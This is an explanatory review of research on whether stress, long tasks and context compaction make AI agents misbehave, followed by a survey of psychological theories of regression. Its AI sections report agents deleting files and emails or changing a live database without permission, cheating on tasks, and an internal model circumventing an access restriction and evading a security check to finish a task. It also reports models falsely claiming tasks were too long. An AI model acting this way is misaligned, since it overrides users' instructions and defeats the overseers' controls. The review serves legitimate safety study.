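Distress is not always what makes models misbehave. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a case where calming a model made its behavior worse. Researchers took transcripts of coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. They cut each transcript just before that action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue under different kinds of steering.

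Steering with the "peaceful" or "relaxed" emotion vectors made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think.

These results are compatible with those from Sonnet 4.5 because they involve different failures. An agent that cheats after many failed attempts has usually recognized the obstacle and is looking for a way around it, whereas an agent that overwrites a colleague's work may not have stopped to consider the risk. Frustration could make the first failure more likely and the second less likely, so more stress doesn't predict a general decline in aligned behavior.

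### Is there a lasting state of stress?

Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of persistent activity in Claude comparable to the tension a stressed person can feel after the cause has gone. The emotion vectors are "local", meaning they reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current text or to what the model is about to write. When a user's emotion differed from the one expected in Claude's reply, activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with activity just before Claude answered. The activity just before the answer correlated strongly (0.87) with the emotion in the reply.

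Earlier emotions can still affect later text because a model can attend to its stored activity for previous tokens. In one test, a user described a marriage as going either well or badly, then announced an anniversary party in identical words. In the model's later layers, the difference between the two versions persisted through the shared words and was large again just before the reply. This suggests that the model's record of past failures is in the conversation, in which case removing the failed attempts from the text should remove most of their influence.

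Local activity can still look like a mood when the text keeps returning to the same problem. In one session Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview used a tool that returned no output on 847 consecutive attempts. Activity on the "desperate" vector rose gradually, and the model wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate". In another session, the model tried to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved. Activity on the same vector rose as the attempts failed, dropped when the model settled for a trivial version of the problem, and spiked when the model doubted that this would work.

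Qwen's activity also fell quickly after it cheated. Task badness dropped from a peak of 6.5% to 0.8% by the end of those runs, but remained at 5.6% in runs where the model kept failing without cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues warn that if training rewards cheating that ends the bad state, that state could become more likely to lead to cheating.

Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, argue that none of this amounts to functional emotion. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. In their view, Claude has learned representations of emotion concepts, which affect its output just as any other part of the context does. The Mythos Preview results complicate this view a little, since steering with emotion vectors changed how much the model deliberated before acting, but they don't show a state that lasts after the text moves on to something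 else.

### Old concepts, newly used

The emotion vectors probably come from the raw training text, because predicting what an angry customer or a desperate character will do next requires some representation of their emotions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the extraction on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. As in Claude, the 171 vectors differed mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was, and this dimension had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings, compared with 0.81 in Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found similar correlations in two small chat models, though how well the vectors captured an emotion's intensity depended on which model had written the stories.

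Neither replication included steering, and the structure is easy to find. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averaging fixed lists of numbers for the words in a text, without running a language model, reproduces much of the evidence that emotion concepts can be detected. This held after removing every comment that named an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected simple word representations to show a similar structure. Finding emotion vectors in a base model is therefore weak evidence of whether that model would cheat when desperate.

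Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest that alignment training may have adapted these patterns to guide the assistant, and that they aren't just "vestigial holdovers from pretraining". Berg and Kaiser's experiments on OLMo 2 32B, reviewed by Jhaveri and colleagues, provide some evidence for this. The base model already had the representation, but its choices hardly depended on whether its internal activity was positive or negative. That dependence emerged during preference optimization. A choice driven by this activity would therefore not be a return to the base model's behavior, though it would rely on a concept learned in pretraining.

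In Sonnet 4.5, alignment training also made the "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" emotion vectors more active and reduced the activity of more intense ones, such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". If pressure makes a model revert to its state before this training, these shifts should reverse together, so a rise in "desperate" alone is weak evidence of reversion.

Training can leave a model more prone to distress than its base version. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) repeatedly told models that their answers to impossible puzzles were wrong. After seven rejections, over 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B contained strong expressions of distress, compared with less than 1% for models from outside Google. To compare base and chat versions fairly, the researchers had both continue the same partly written replies. When the partial reply was neutral, Gemma's chat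 version introduced strong distress in 6% of continuations and its base version in 2%. Alignment training had the opposite effect in Qwen and OLMo, where it reduced distress. A further round of preference optimization on 280 pairs of replies cut Gemma's rate of highly frustrated responses across the tests from 35% to 0.3%.

Anthropic made a similar comparison for misconduct by Mythos Preview. It cut transcripts just before a misaligned action and had both the base model and the final model continue them. Many of the behaviors were present in the base model, but the final model cheated on tasks and overstepped the user's request more often, while deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. Anthropic cautions that the transcripts may have contained hints of misconduct before the cut, and that a base model's natural behavior in such sessions is hard to define. The transcripts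 also came from trained models that had misbehaved, which could inflate the final model's rates, although this would also apply to destructive actions, which were less common in the final model. On these figures, a model that reverted to its base behavior under pressure would cheat less.

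## Does conduct worsen on long tasks or when a real budget runs low?

Most of the scarcity in the agent tests was described rather than real. In PropensityBench, agents received messages that time and computing power were running out, but neither was. Agents do face real limits, including the size of the context window (the most text a model can read at once), the tokens they may spend on reasoning, and the number of instructions they can follow at the same time. Researchers have measured the effects of these limits on ability more often than on safety.

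### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a limited number of staff using an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When the model met a restriction in its working environment, it often kept looking for a way past it, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. Around May 2026, OpenAI had announced that the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry.

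In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but a public benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour getting past the restriction that blocked outside access, and published the result. Earlier models gave up on getting past the restriction. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and evaded a security check in the way. It openly stated that it was evading the check, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

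OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can halt it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

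OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. It published no figures for this and didn't describe the training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the misconduct came from forgetting. Forgetting can't explain the evaded security check, because the model described the obstacle while working around it. The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *openai shares some alignment problems* that better memory for instructions reduces incidents, but that a model that circumvents restrictions to finish its task is misaligned in a more basic way.

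This persistence is the opposite of reversion, since a model that reverted toward the earlier models' behavior would have given up sooner and done less harm. The comparison is loose because the earlier models were not checkpoints of this one.

A longer run also gives any model more chances to do something wrong, as the extra rounds in PropensityBench did. More incidents on long runs therefore do not necessarily mean that the model's behavior has changed.

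### Rules lost in a summary

An agent can stop following a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. When the record of its work approaches the limit of the context window, the surrounding software usually has a model summarize it, deletes the original text, and continues from the summary, a process called compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterward, when a user message prompted it to continue but did not authorize any deletion, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction to wait remained in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

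Restating the rule after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing rule was only part of the problem. In one session, the summary also misstated the task as making deletions rather than suggesting them.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) compared rules that exist only in the conversation with norms that models also learn in training. Seven models received a policy and later a request that would violate it. They violated the policy in 0% of cases while its full text was in view and in 30% after compaction. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for five company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for four safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number.

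This pattern is evidence against reversion. Compaction doesn't change the model's weights, and a return to base-model behavior should also have weakened the norms from alignment training, which the agents mostly kept. Compliance also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the company-specific rules in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summary and in 53% when it continued from one by DeepSeek, with 15 runs in each case.

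*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pressure makes missing rules more dangerous. Five models carried out legitimate tasks in a simulated workplace, and every task had a permitted way to finish. The researchers varied whether the prompt described the task as urgent, whether a summary left out the rules, and whether a forbidden action was available. The table shows how often the models took the forbidden action when it was available, with 150 runs in each cell.

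| Rules in the context | No urgency | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Removed | 49.3% | 60.7% |

Urgency made little difference while the rules were visible, much as raising the stakes had no effect in *Instrumental Choices*. Once the rules were gone, urgency raised the rate of forbidden actions by 11 percentage points, though one of the five models became slightly less likely to take them. In ten further kinds of task, all urgent, agents took the forbidden action in 62% of runs without the rules and in none with them. Shortening the context did not cause violations by itself. On four of those tasks, agents broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when it kept them.

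These failures are weak evidence about an agent's willingness to obey, because an agent that can't see a rule isn't choosing to break it. Ying and colleagues also removed the rules on purpose, so the rates they report show what can happen after a bad summary but can't be used to estimate how often summaries are bad.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what summaries omit during hours-long tasks. In one benchmark, agents rebuild an existing program from scratch under three anti-cheating rules, which forbid copying, internet access and wrapping the original program. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the software's prompt called for a summary that kept constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted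 2.73.

Summaries also dropped instructions selectively in 44 real coding sessions. They lost 6.2% of the users' instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer what to build from its files, but the other instructions may exist only in the conversation.

None of this explains why agents in the study cheated. Salle and colleagues found that cheating began before the first summary, when all three rules were still in the context. They suggest that cheating may instead lead agents to leave the rule out of their summaries, since an agent that is already cheating has little reason to restate it.

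Some models summarize their context much earlier than they need to. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) allowed models to choose when to summarize. When told to wait until the context was 85% full, Kimi typically made its first summary at about 84% of a 128,000-token budget. Without that instruction, the first summary typically came at 29% for Kimi and 16% for Claude Opus. The experiment measured timing and efficiency, not safety, but summarizing earlier usually means summarizing more often, and each summary can omit a rule the model was given.

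One remedy is to store constraints separately. Wang and colleagues used a program that extracts a user's constraints and attaches them to each summary. This preserved over 90% of the constraints, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary methods they tested.

### Rules that are still in view

Models can also stop following a rule that is still in the context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models read a policy with eight rules and then debug a web application. Three of the rules required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules.

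With 20 extra tool descriptions in the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It included the required incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed results broke prohibitions more often than requirements, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. The conversations reached about 35,000 tokens, far below the models' context limits.

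Gamage attributes the decline to attention spread over more text, but that alone doesn't explain why compliance with requirements held up. Each reply that includes the incident number may reinforce that requirement by adding an example to the context, whereas a reply without bullet points contains no visible reminder of the ban. The rules also covered only formatting, as stand-ins for security policies, so the results may not carry over to behavior that alignment training reinforces. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 models responded safely to plainly stated harmful requests an average of 100% of the time with no added context and 95% with 64,000 tokens of it, although Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

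### How errors grow with the load

A model that breaks a rule on a long task may have misapplied the rule or lost its place in the work. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, separated these errors with a deliberately meaningless task. The model receives a text of random words and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another, and must copy the text with every replacement made. Kutomanov varied the length of the text, the number of rules and the share of words to replace, and tracked each word's position in the answer and each rule's position in the list.

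A program lined up each answer with the correct text, word by word, and scored three things. Synchronization, S, is the share of positions where the answer and the correct text line up, with no word skipped or inserted. Rule execution, H, is the chance of a correct replacement where they do. Misfires, F, are cases where the model applies a rule to a word it doesn't cover. If π is the share of words that need replacing, the expected share of correct positions is

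S × [π × H + (1 − π) × (1 − F)].

Suppose a model keeps its place for 90% of positions and a quarter of the words need replacing. If it replaces 80% of those correctly and wrongly changes 2% of the others, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.98), or about 84%. An earlier analysis of GPT-4o mini didn't separate these errors, and at most 16% of the failures it recorded were wrong replacements. The rest involved the model losing its place or came from the cruder scoring method.

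The table shows when each of seven models, most of them small, fell to 50% correct replacements as the number of rules or the length of the answer grew.

| Model | Number of rules | Length of answer (words) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 18,382 (extrapolated) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34 | 842 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24 | 169,628 (extrapolated) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 19 | 4,524 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17 | 39,459 |
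| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 15 | 932 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10 | 197 |

All seven models followed rules less well later in the answer and further down the list. Adding rules reduced correct replacements in five models. For GPT-4.1 mini, each doubling of the number of rules cut the odds of a correct replacement by about 43%, which would lower a success rate of 80% to about 70%. Adding rules made little difference in the other two models over the range tested, so a model that handles many rules may still get worse quickly over a long answer.

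Performance followed no common curve as load increased, and some measures improved. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite kept track of its place better in longer texts, and its odds of making a wrong replacement fell sixfold when every word needed replacing. Kutomanov also cites an earlier study in which, depending on the model, performance fell suddenly, steadily or exponentially as instructions accumulated.

These results concern ability, since swapping random words has no moral content and the study included no harmful requests. They suggest that some apparent disobedience under a heavy load may be ordinary error. A tester can check for this by including harmless rules of similar difficulty.

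### Running short of tokens

A model may give up because it wrongly expects to run out of tokens. Developers informally call this context anxiety. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. All the problems fitted within the models' limits, but the models sometimes gave up and claimed that the task was too long. The share of failures that happened this way ranged from 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73.4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

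Models that expressed this concern overestimated the tokens their answers had needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. The researchers asked for these estimates only after the answers were finished, so the estimates are weak evidence that overestimating made the models give up. Fine-tuning on successful solutions that didn't express the concern cut the behavior by more than half. The study measured ability rather than conduct, since abandoning a puzzle doesn't break a rule.

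There is evidence on how shortened reasoning affects safety. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cut off the reasoning of four open models at different points and had each model answer several times from there. After 20% of the reasoning, a model almost always made the same choice each time about whether to refuse a given request. Capping the reasoning at that point would therefore seldom change whether the model refuses.

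Removing reasoning left a model's usual decision to comply or refuse unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning did change the decision, it made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, OLMo 3 7B and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. A tight reasoning budget could therefore make some models more cautious.

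*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found a larger role for reasoning. In four open models, holding a particular piece of reasoning fixed made the decision to refuse or comply much more consistent, so the models hadn't fully decided beforehand. For some prompts, different opening sentences in the reasoning led to opposite outcomes. The two studies' findings are compatible if early reasoning often settles the decision. But both studies concern single requests, and neither tested whether an agent partway through a task would break a rule to finish within its remaining tokens or tool calls.

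## What is regression in psychology, and how good is the evidence?

Psychologists use "regression" to mean either going back to something a person used to do or becoming simpler or more childish. The best-known theories combine the two meanings, and the evidence for those theories is mostly weak. The evidence is much better for the narrower claim that a particular learned response can return under known conditions.

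### Losing the newest functions first

The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson described an early version of the idea of regression in lectures in 1884. He thought that the nervous system had evolved from simple, automatic and firmly organized functions to complex, voluntary and loosely organized ones. In his view, disease reverses this order, a process he called dissolution. The newest and most complex functions fail first, and the older ones continue without their control.

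Jackson therefore separated what damage removes from what it releases. A patient with damage to the brain's language areas may be unable to make a statement but still swear when annoyed. The damage removed the ability to make statements, and the undamaged parts of the brain produce the swearing. Reflexes are another example. A newborn baby grips anything that strokes its palm, but this reflex disappears within months. It can return in adults with damage to the frontal lobes, which suggests that the healthy brain had been suppressing it.

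The order of loss is less regular for more complicated abilities. In 1941, the linguist Roman Jakobson proposed that people with aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) lose speech sounds in the reverse of the order in which children learn them. Later researchers compared the two orders and found some similarities but no general reversal. What a patient loses depends largely on which part of the brain is damaged.

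### Freud's return to an earlier stage

Freud discussed Jackson's work in his 1891 book on aphasia. In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900), he used regression to explain why dreams consist mostly of images. He supposed that when a person is awake, excitation travels from perception through memory toward action. He thought sleep blocks the way to action, so a thought travels backward toward perception and becomes something the dreamer seems to see.

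In 1914, Freud distinguished three kinds of regression. Topographical regression is the backward movement from thought toward perception. Temporal regression is a return to older mental formations, such as a childhood wish. Formal regression is the use of more primitive means of expression, such as a picture in place of an argument. A worried employee's dream of standing in front of an old schoolteacher could illustrate all three. It turns the worry into a scene, draws on childhood and expresses the worry without words.

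Freud thought the three kinds of regression were "one at bottom" because what is older in time is also more primitive in form (quoted in No Subject, an online encyclopedia of psychoanalysis). In *Regression*, Rubovits-Seitz and Kohut also treat them as three descriptions of a single phenomenon.

Freud also tried to explain why a person under strain returns to one stage rather than another. In his theory, sexual energy, or libido, passes through stages in childhood, centered first on the mouth, then the anus and then the genitals. Some of it can stay attached to an early stage, which he called fixation. When an adult can't satisfy a need in a mature way, the libido falls back to the stage where the fixation is strongest. Freud compared this to a migrating people who leave detachments at camps along the way and retreat to the strongest when they meet an obstacle. Two people under the same strain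 should therefore regress to different stages, depending on their childhoods.

His follower Karl Abraham worked this out in a table that assigned disorders to stages, for example compulsion neurosis to the late anal stage and hysteria to the early genital stage.

Analysts usually inferred a patient's fixation from the adult symptoms it was supposed to explain, but a proper test needs separate evidence about the patient's childhood. The psychologists Seymour Fisher and Roger Greenberg reviewed the research in 1977 and again in 1996. They found some support for the groups of traits Freud described, such as orderliness going together with stinginess, but little for his claim that these traits come from experiences such as toilet training.

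Doctors still use the word without committing to this theory. Lokko and Stern (2015), in *Regression*, write for hospital doctors whose adult patients act like children, for instance by throwing tantrums when distressed. They treat regression as something to diagnose and manage, alongside other possible causes of the same behavior. Used this way, the word describes how the behavior looks to the doctor and doesn't require evidence that the patient threw similar tantrums as a child.

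### Going back or becoming more primitive

In *Frustration and Regression*, Barker, Dembo and Lewin (1941) argued that Freud's term "regression" conflated two separate questions, and they gave each its own name. Let B₁, B₂ and B₃ be a person's behavior in equivalent situations at three successive times.

Retrogression: B₂ ≠ B₁, but B₃ = B₁.

Regression: B₃ is more primitive than B₂.

Retrogression is a return to a person's own past behavior, whether or not that behavior was more primitive, while regression is a change to more primitive behavior, whether or not the person ever behaved that way before. When a child who acted babyishly during an illness recovers, the child retrogresses by returning to an earlier way of behaving, but this is the opposite of regression because the behavior becomes less primitive. The psychiatrist and psychologist William McDougall described soldiers with shell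 shock who regressed without retrogressing. Their behavior was childlike, but it was new and didn't have to match their own behavior as children.

"More primitive" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the observer's taste. Barker and colleagues used normal children as their scale, so a child regresses if their behavior changes from what is typical of older children to what is typical of younger ones. They warned that even this can mislead. A two-year-old girl who envies her baby brother may copy his crying and table manners. They called this pseudo-regression, because she may be skillfully playing a part and still be able to act her age.

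They also distinguished situational regression, which ends when the person leaves the situation, from established regression, which persists even in favorable conditions. Experiments on people can ethically produce only the situational kind.

### Thirty children and a wire partition

Barker and colleagues tested whether frustration makes play more primitive, even play unrelated to the frustrated wish. They expected strong tension to make a person's mind less differentiated, so that behavior in general would become less varied and less organized.

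They studied 30 children aged 28 to 61 months from the preschools of the Iowa Child Welfare Research Station. On the first visit, each child played freely for half an hour with simple toys, including a doll, a truck and trailer, a telephone receiver, crayons, boats and a fishing pole. An experimenter sat in the room and pretended to work, while an observer watched through a one-way screen.

On the second visit, the room was twice as large. The new half contained a doll house with electric lights, a table laid for tea and a toy lake with real water, beaches and a lighthouse. The child played there for 5 to 15 minutes, until thoroughly absorbed. The experimenter then put the simple toys back in the old half, led the child to them, lowered a wire partition and fastened it with a large padlock. For the next half hour, the child could see the better toys but not reach them. Afterward the experimenter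 raised the partition and let the child play with everything.

The researchers rated each stretch of play for "constructiveness" on a scale from 2 to 8. Merely handling a toy scored 2, and elaborate, imaginative play scored 7 or 8. A child's overall score was the average rating, weighted by time:

mean constructiveness = Σ(rating × duration) / Σ(duration).

In free play, one child with the fishing pole fished from a boat, caught a duck and took it home. This play lasted five minutes and scored 7. In the frustration session, the same child swung the line while looking through the partition, which lasted 25 seconds and scored 2. Another child, aged four and a half, drew a house with many windows in the first session but described a drawing in the second as "just something".

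The average score fell from 4.99 to 3.94. In free play, scores rose by about 0.06 points per month of mental age, so a fall of 1.05 points equals the expected difference between two children 17.3 months apart in mental age. The researchers also grouped the children by how much time they had spent trying to get past the partition or leave the room. They treated more time spent this way as a sign of stronger frustration.

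| Children | Number | Average change in score | Equivalent in months of mental age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | −1.1 | −17.3 |
| Youngest (28–41 months) | 10 | −0.6 | −9.6 |
| Older (42–61 months) | 20 | −1.3 | −21.5 |
| Strongly frustrated | 20 | −1.5 | −24 |
| Weakly frustrated | 10 | −0.2 | −4 |

The children varied widely around the average. Play scores fell in 25 children, by as much as 3.46 points, and rose in 5, by as much as 1.88. All five children whose scores rose were in the weakly frustrated group. That group also included the child with the largest fall, and without that child its average would have risen slightly.

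The average fall has a standard error of 0.24 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size in months is much less certain. The 95% interval runs from about 9 to 25 months, and allowing for error in converting points to months would widen it.

The design has more serious problems. Free play always came first, so the children had already played with the simple toys before the frustration session. Some of the decline could have come from boredom with those toys, or from the contrast with much better ones. A second group that played twice without the partition would have helped to separate these causes. One person also scored most of the records and could often tell which session a record came from, because many of them mentioned the partition.

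In his 1942 *Review of Frustration and Regression*, the sociologist Faris dismissed the difference as "not very impressive". He pointed out that only 17 of the 30 children's highest ratings fell. This is a good objection to any claim that the children had lost an ability, because the other 13 matched or exceeded their previous best. But the highest ratings are less reliable than the averages, because some are based on less than a minute of play.

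Even if the 17.3-month fall is accurate, it doesn't mean that the children played as they themselves had 17 months earlier, because the researchers had no records of how they played then. By the researchers' own definitions, the experiment measured regression and couldn't have detected retrogression.

### Disruption without a return

In the early 1950s, the psychologists Child and Waterhouse offered a simpler explanation. According to Lowe (1959), in *Individual differences in reaction to failure*, they argued that frustration produces competing responses, and lowers the quality of a second activity to the extent that it does so. A frustrated child keeps trying to reach the better toys and worries or gets angry about losing them, which interferes with playing. A five-year-old who keeps stopping to look through a partition will play in short, simple bursts, which will score as low on the scale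 as a three-year-old's play.

Some of the original results fit this explanation well. Barker and colleagues separately scored "primary" play, which had the child's full attention. For the 28 children who showed primary play in both sessions, its average score fell by 0.76 points, from 5.11 to 4.35. Visible distraction therefore seems to account for roughly a quarter of the original fall. The rest could come from distraction that an observer can't see, because a child may keep thinking about the lake while looking at a truck.

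The most frustrated children also showed disruption that appeared when they focused on the blocked goal and stopped when they turned to something else. One 45-month-old boy, who sometimes stuttered at school, didn't stutter in free play. In the frustration session, he stuttered and left sentences unfinished when he talked about getting to the other toys, but the stutter stopped when he talked about the window or the toys he had. A general return to a younger level of speech should have affected both topics.

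Waterhouse and Child then ran their own experiment. Participants filled in a questionnaire about how they usually respond to frustration, including how much they dwell on past humiliations and how easily they get distracted, before working on intellectual and motor tasks. The experimenter repeatedly told one group that they were doing very badly and gave the other group the impression of mild success. Being told they were doing badly made participants prone to distracting reactions perform slightly worse, but made the others perform much better.

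Lowe considers this result inconclusive, because the theory predicted a decline in the first group and the main effect was an improvement in the second. He suggests that failure also increased motivation, which the experiment didn't measure. But the improvement is a problem for the idea that frustration in itself makes behavior more primitive. Similarly, some weakly frustrated children in Iowa played better.

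Lewin, Barker and Dembo (1941) were less committed to a single cause than their critics implied. In *Theory of Regression in Frustration*, a section of the same monograph's final chapter, they suggested that tension might have made the children's minds less differentiated, that two competing goals might have disorganized their behavior, or that the adult's interruption might have left them too insecure to start a long game. They left the question open and thought the cause probably differed from child to child. Child and Waterhouse later proposed an explanation close to the idea of competing goals.

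They did reject Freud's explanation for this experiment, that people turn to a less mature satisfaction because they can't get the mature one. Nothing prevented the children from playing with the simple toys as constructively as before. When a child treated those toys as a real substitute for the better ones, play became more constructive.

To tell regression from disruption, an experimenter would need to compare how frustrated children play with how younger children play in calm conditions, and with how children of the same age play when they are distracted by something interesting but not frustrated. A single scale of play quality can't separate regression from disruption, because immature play and interrupted play both score low.

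### Performing below one's best

Falling below one's best level may be so common that no special process is needed to explain it. The developmental psychologist Kurt Fischer, who published his theory of skills in 1980, argued that a person has a range of levels. The optimal level is the best a person can do with support, such as an example to follow. The functional level is what the person does without support, and it is usually lower.

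Fischer and his colleagues demonstrated this with stories about children being nice or mean to each other. In the supported condition, an adult acted out a complicated story, perhaps one in which a character is nice and mean at the same time, and the child retold it. In the unsupported condition, the child made up a story. Seven-year-olds who could retell a complicated story made up much simpler ones minutes later, then returned to the higher level when the adult helped again.

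The complicated story depended on both the children's own skill and the help they received. Without that help they could do worse, even though nobody had frustrated them and they hadn't lost any skill. Stress could likewise lower people's performance by several levels if it makes them stop using notes, asking for advice or looking at examples.

Dropping to a lower level can also help people learn. Nira Granott, who worked with Fischer, asked adults to find out how small robots worked without telling them what the robots responded to. The adults began with simple actions, such as waving a hand over the robot, and gradually built up an explanation. When the robot did something unexpected, they went back to simple actions, which might have looked like regression to an observer who didn't see them work their way up again.

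### A reversal in moral reasoning

Lawrence Kohlberg claimed that people's moral reasoning develops through a fixed series of stages and doesn't go backward. At stage 2, people reason from self-interest and fair exchange. At stage 4 they appeal to law and social order, and at stage 5 to the rights and principles that justify laws. But in 1969, Kohlberg and Richard Kramer reported an apparent exception from a study that followed the same people over several years. Between the end of high school and the middle of college, about 20% of the middle-class students dropped from a mixture of stages 4 and 5 to reasoning that scored as stage 2. These students argued that morality was relative and that people should do as they liked. By age 25, all of them had returned to the higher stages.

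Kohlberg and Kramer at first accepted this as a real, temporary regression. In a 1974 paper, Elliot Turiel argued that the students were instead in transition between stages. They had seen that a society's rules can't be their own justification, but they hadn't yet found anything to replace them. Unlike a ten-year-old at stage 2, who simply reasons from self-interest, these students understood conventional morality and argued against it. The two groups' answers got similar scores because the scoring was based more on their conclusions than on the reasoning behind them.

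Kohlberg came to agree, and placed the students at a transitional stage "4½". He and his colleagues also rewrote the scoring rules. In 1983, Anne Colby, Kohlberg and two colleagues published a new analysis of 58 men whom they had interviewed every few years for two decades. Under the new rules, scores fell from one interview to the next only about one time in twenty, less often than expected from measurement error alone.

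The researchers revised the scoring partly because the old results conflicted with the theory, so the near absence of reversals isn't fully independent support for the theory. But Turiel's objection doesn't depend on the new scores. Two people can give the same answer for different reasons, so giving an answer typical of an earlier stage doesn't show that someone has returned to that stage.

Moral reasoning also varies with the setting. Kohlberg, Peter Scharf and Joseph Hickey found that prisoners tended to reason at a lower stage about dilemmas set in prison than about standard ones. Like Fischer's children, the prisoners had more than one level available.

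### Old responses that come back

The evidence for retrogression is strongest where researchers have trained both the old response and the new one. In 1940, the psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer gave rats mild electric shocks through the floor of a cage. One group learned to reduce the shock by sitting up on their hind legs, and then to switch it off by pressing a pedal. A second group learned only to press the pedal. When Mowrer also electrified the pedal, rats in the first group tended to go back to sitting up, while those in the second kept pressing, a difference explained by their earlier training. Barker and colleagues classed animal experiments like this one as retrogression because there is no reason to think that sitting up is more primitive than pressing a pedal.

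Most later work concerns extinction. A rat freezes when it hears a tone that has regularly come before a shock. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing. Ivan Pavlov, who studied the same process in dogs, had already found that an extinguished response can return after a rest. It can also return when the setting changes or when a newer response stops being rewarded. Extinction must therefore leave much of the original learning in place.

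*Spontaneous recovery* is the return of an extinguished response with time alone. Gregory Quirk (2002) extinguished rats' fear of a tone and then tested different groups after delays of up to 14 days. Freezing recovered gradually, and by day 10 it was as strong as before extinction. But when Quirk extinguished it again, it faded faster than it had the first time, so the rats had kept some memory of extinction even after freezing had fully returned.

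*Renewal* is the return of a response after a change of setting. In an experiment by Hans Crombag and Yavin Shaham (2002), rats spent 10 days pressing a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine. For the next 20 days, the lever delivered only salt water, and some rats spent this period in a different chamber. When these rats returned to the original chamber, where the lever still delivered no drug, they pressed it much more than rats that had stayed in one chamber throughout.

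Renewal is most reliable when an animal returns to the original setting. The effect is weaker when the animal moves to a new setting after extinction in the original one, and several early lever-pressing experiments found none. In 2011, Mark Bouton and colleagues did find renewal in a new setting, using food rewards, but it was smaller than the renewal from returning to the original setting.

*Resurgence* is the return of an old response when a newer one is no longer rewarded. Therapists see it in children with severe destructive behavior. In a common treatment, the therapist teaches the child to ask for what they want, for instance by handing over a card, and stops rewarding the destructive behavior. Later the therapist grants the request less often, because parents and teachers can't always respond at once. Adam Briggs and colleagues (2018) reviewed 25 courses of this treatment and found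 that destructive behavior resurged in 19 of them (76%) as rewards became less frequent.

Resurgence comes closest to Freud's idea that people return to an earlier way of satisfying a need when a mature one stops working. But the old response need not be childish or come from a childhood stage. Resurgence depends on which responses earned rewards in the past and which earn them now.

The evidence that fear can return after extinction has proved more reliable than claims to have prevented its return. In 2010, Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported that people's fear did not come back if the researchers reminded them of the original training 10 minutes before extinction. The reminder was meant to make the old memory changeable, so that extinction could rewrite it. In 2020, Natalia Chalkia and colleagues published a preregistered replication and did not find the effect.

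### Stress and habit

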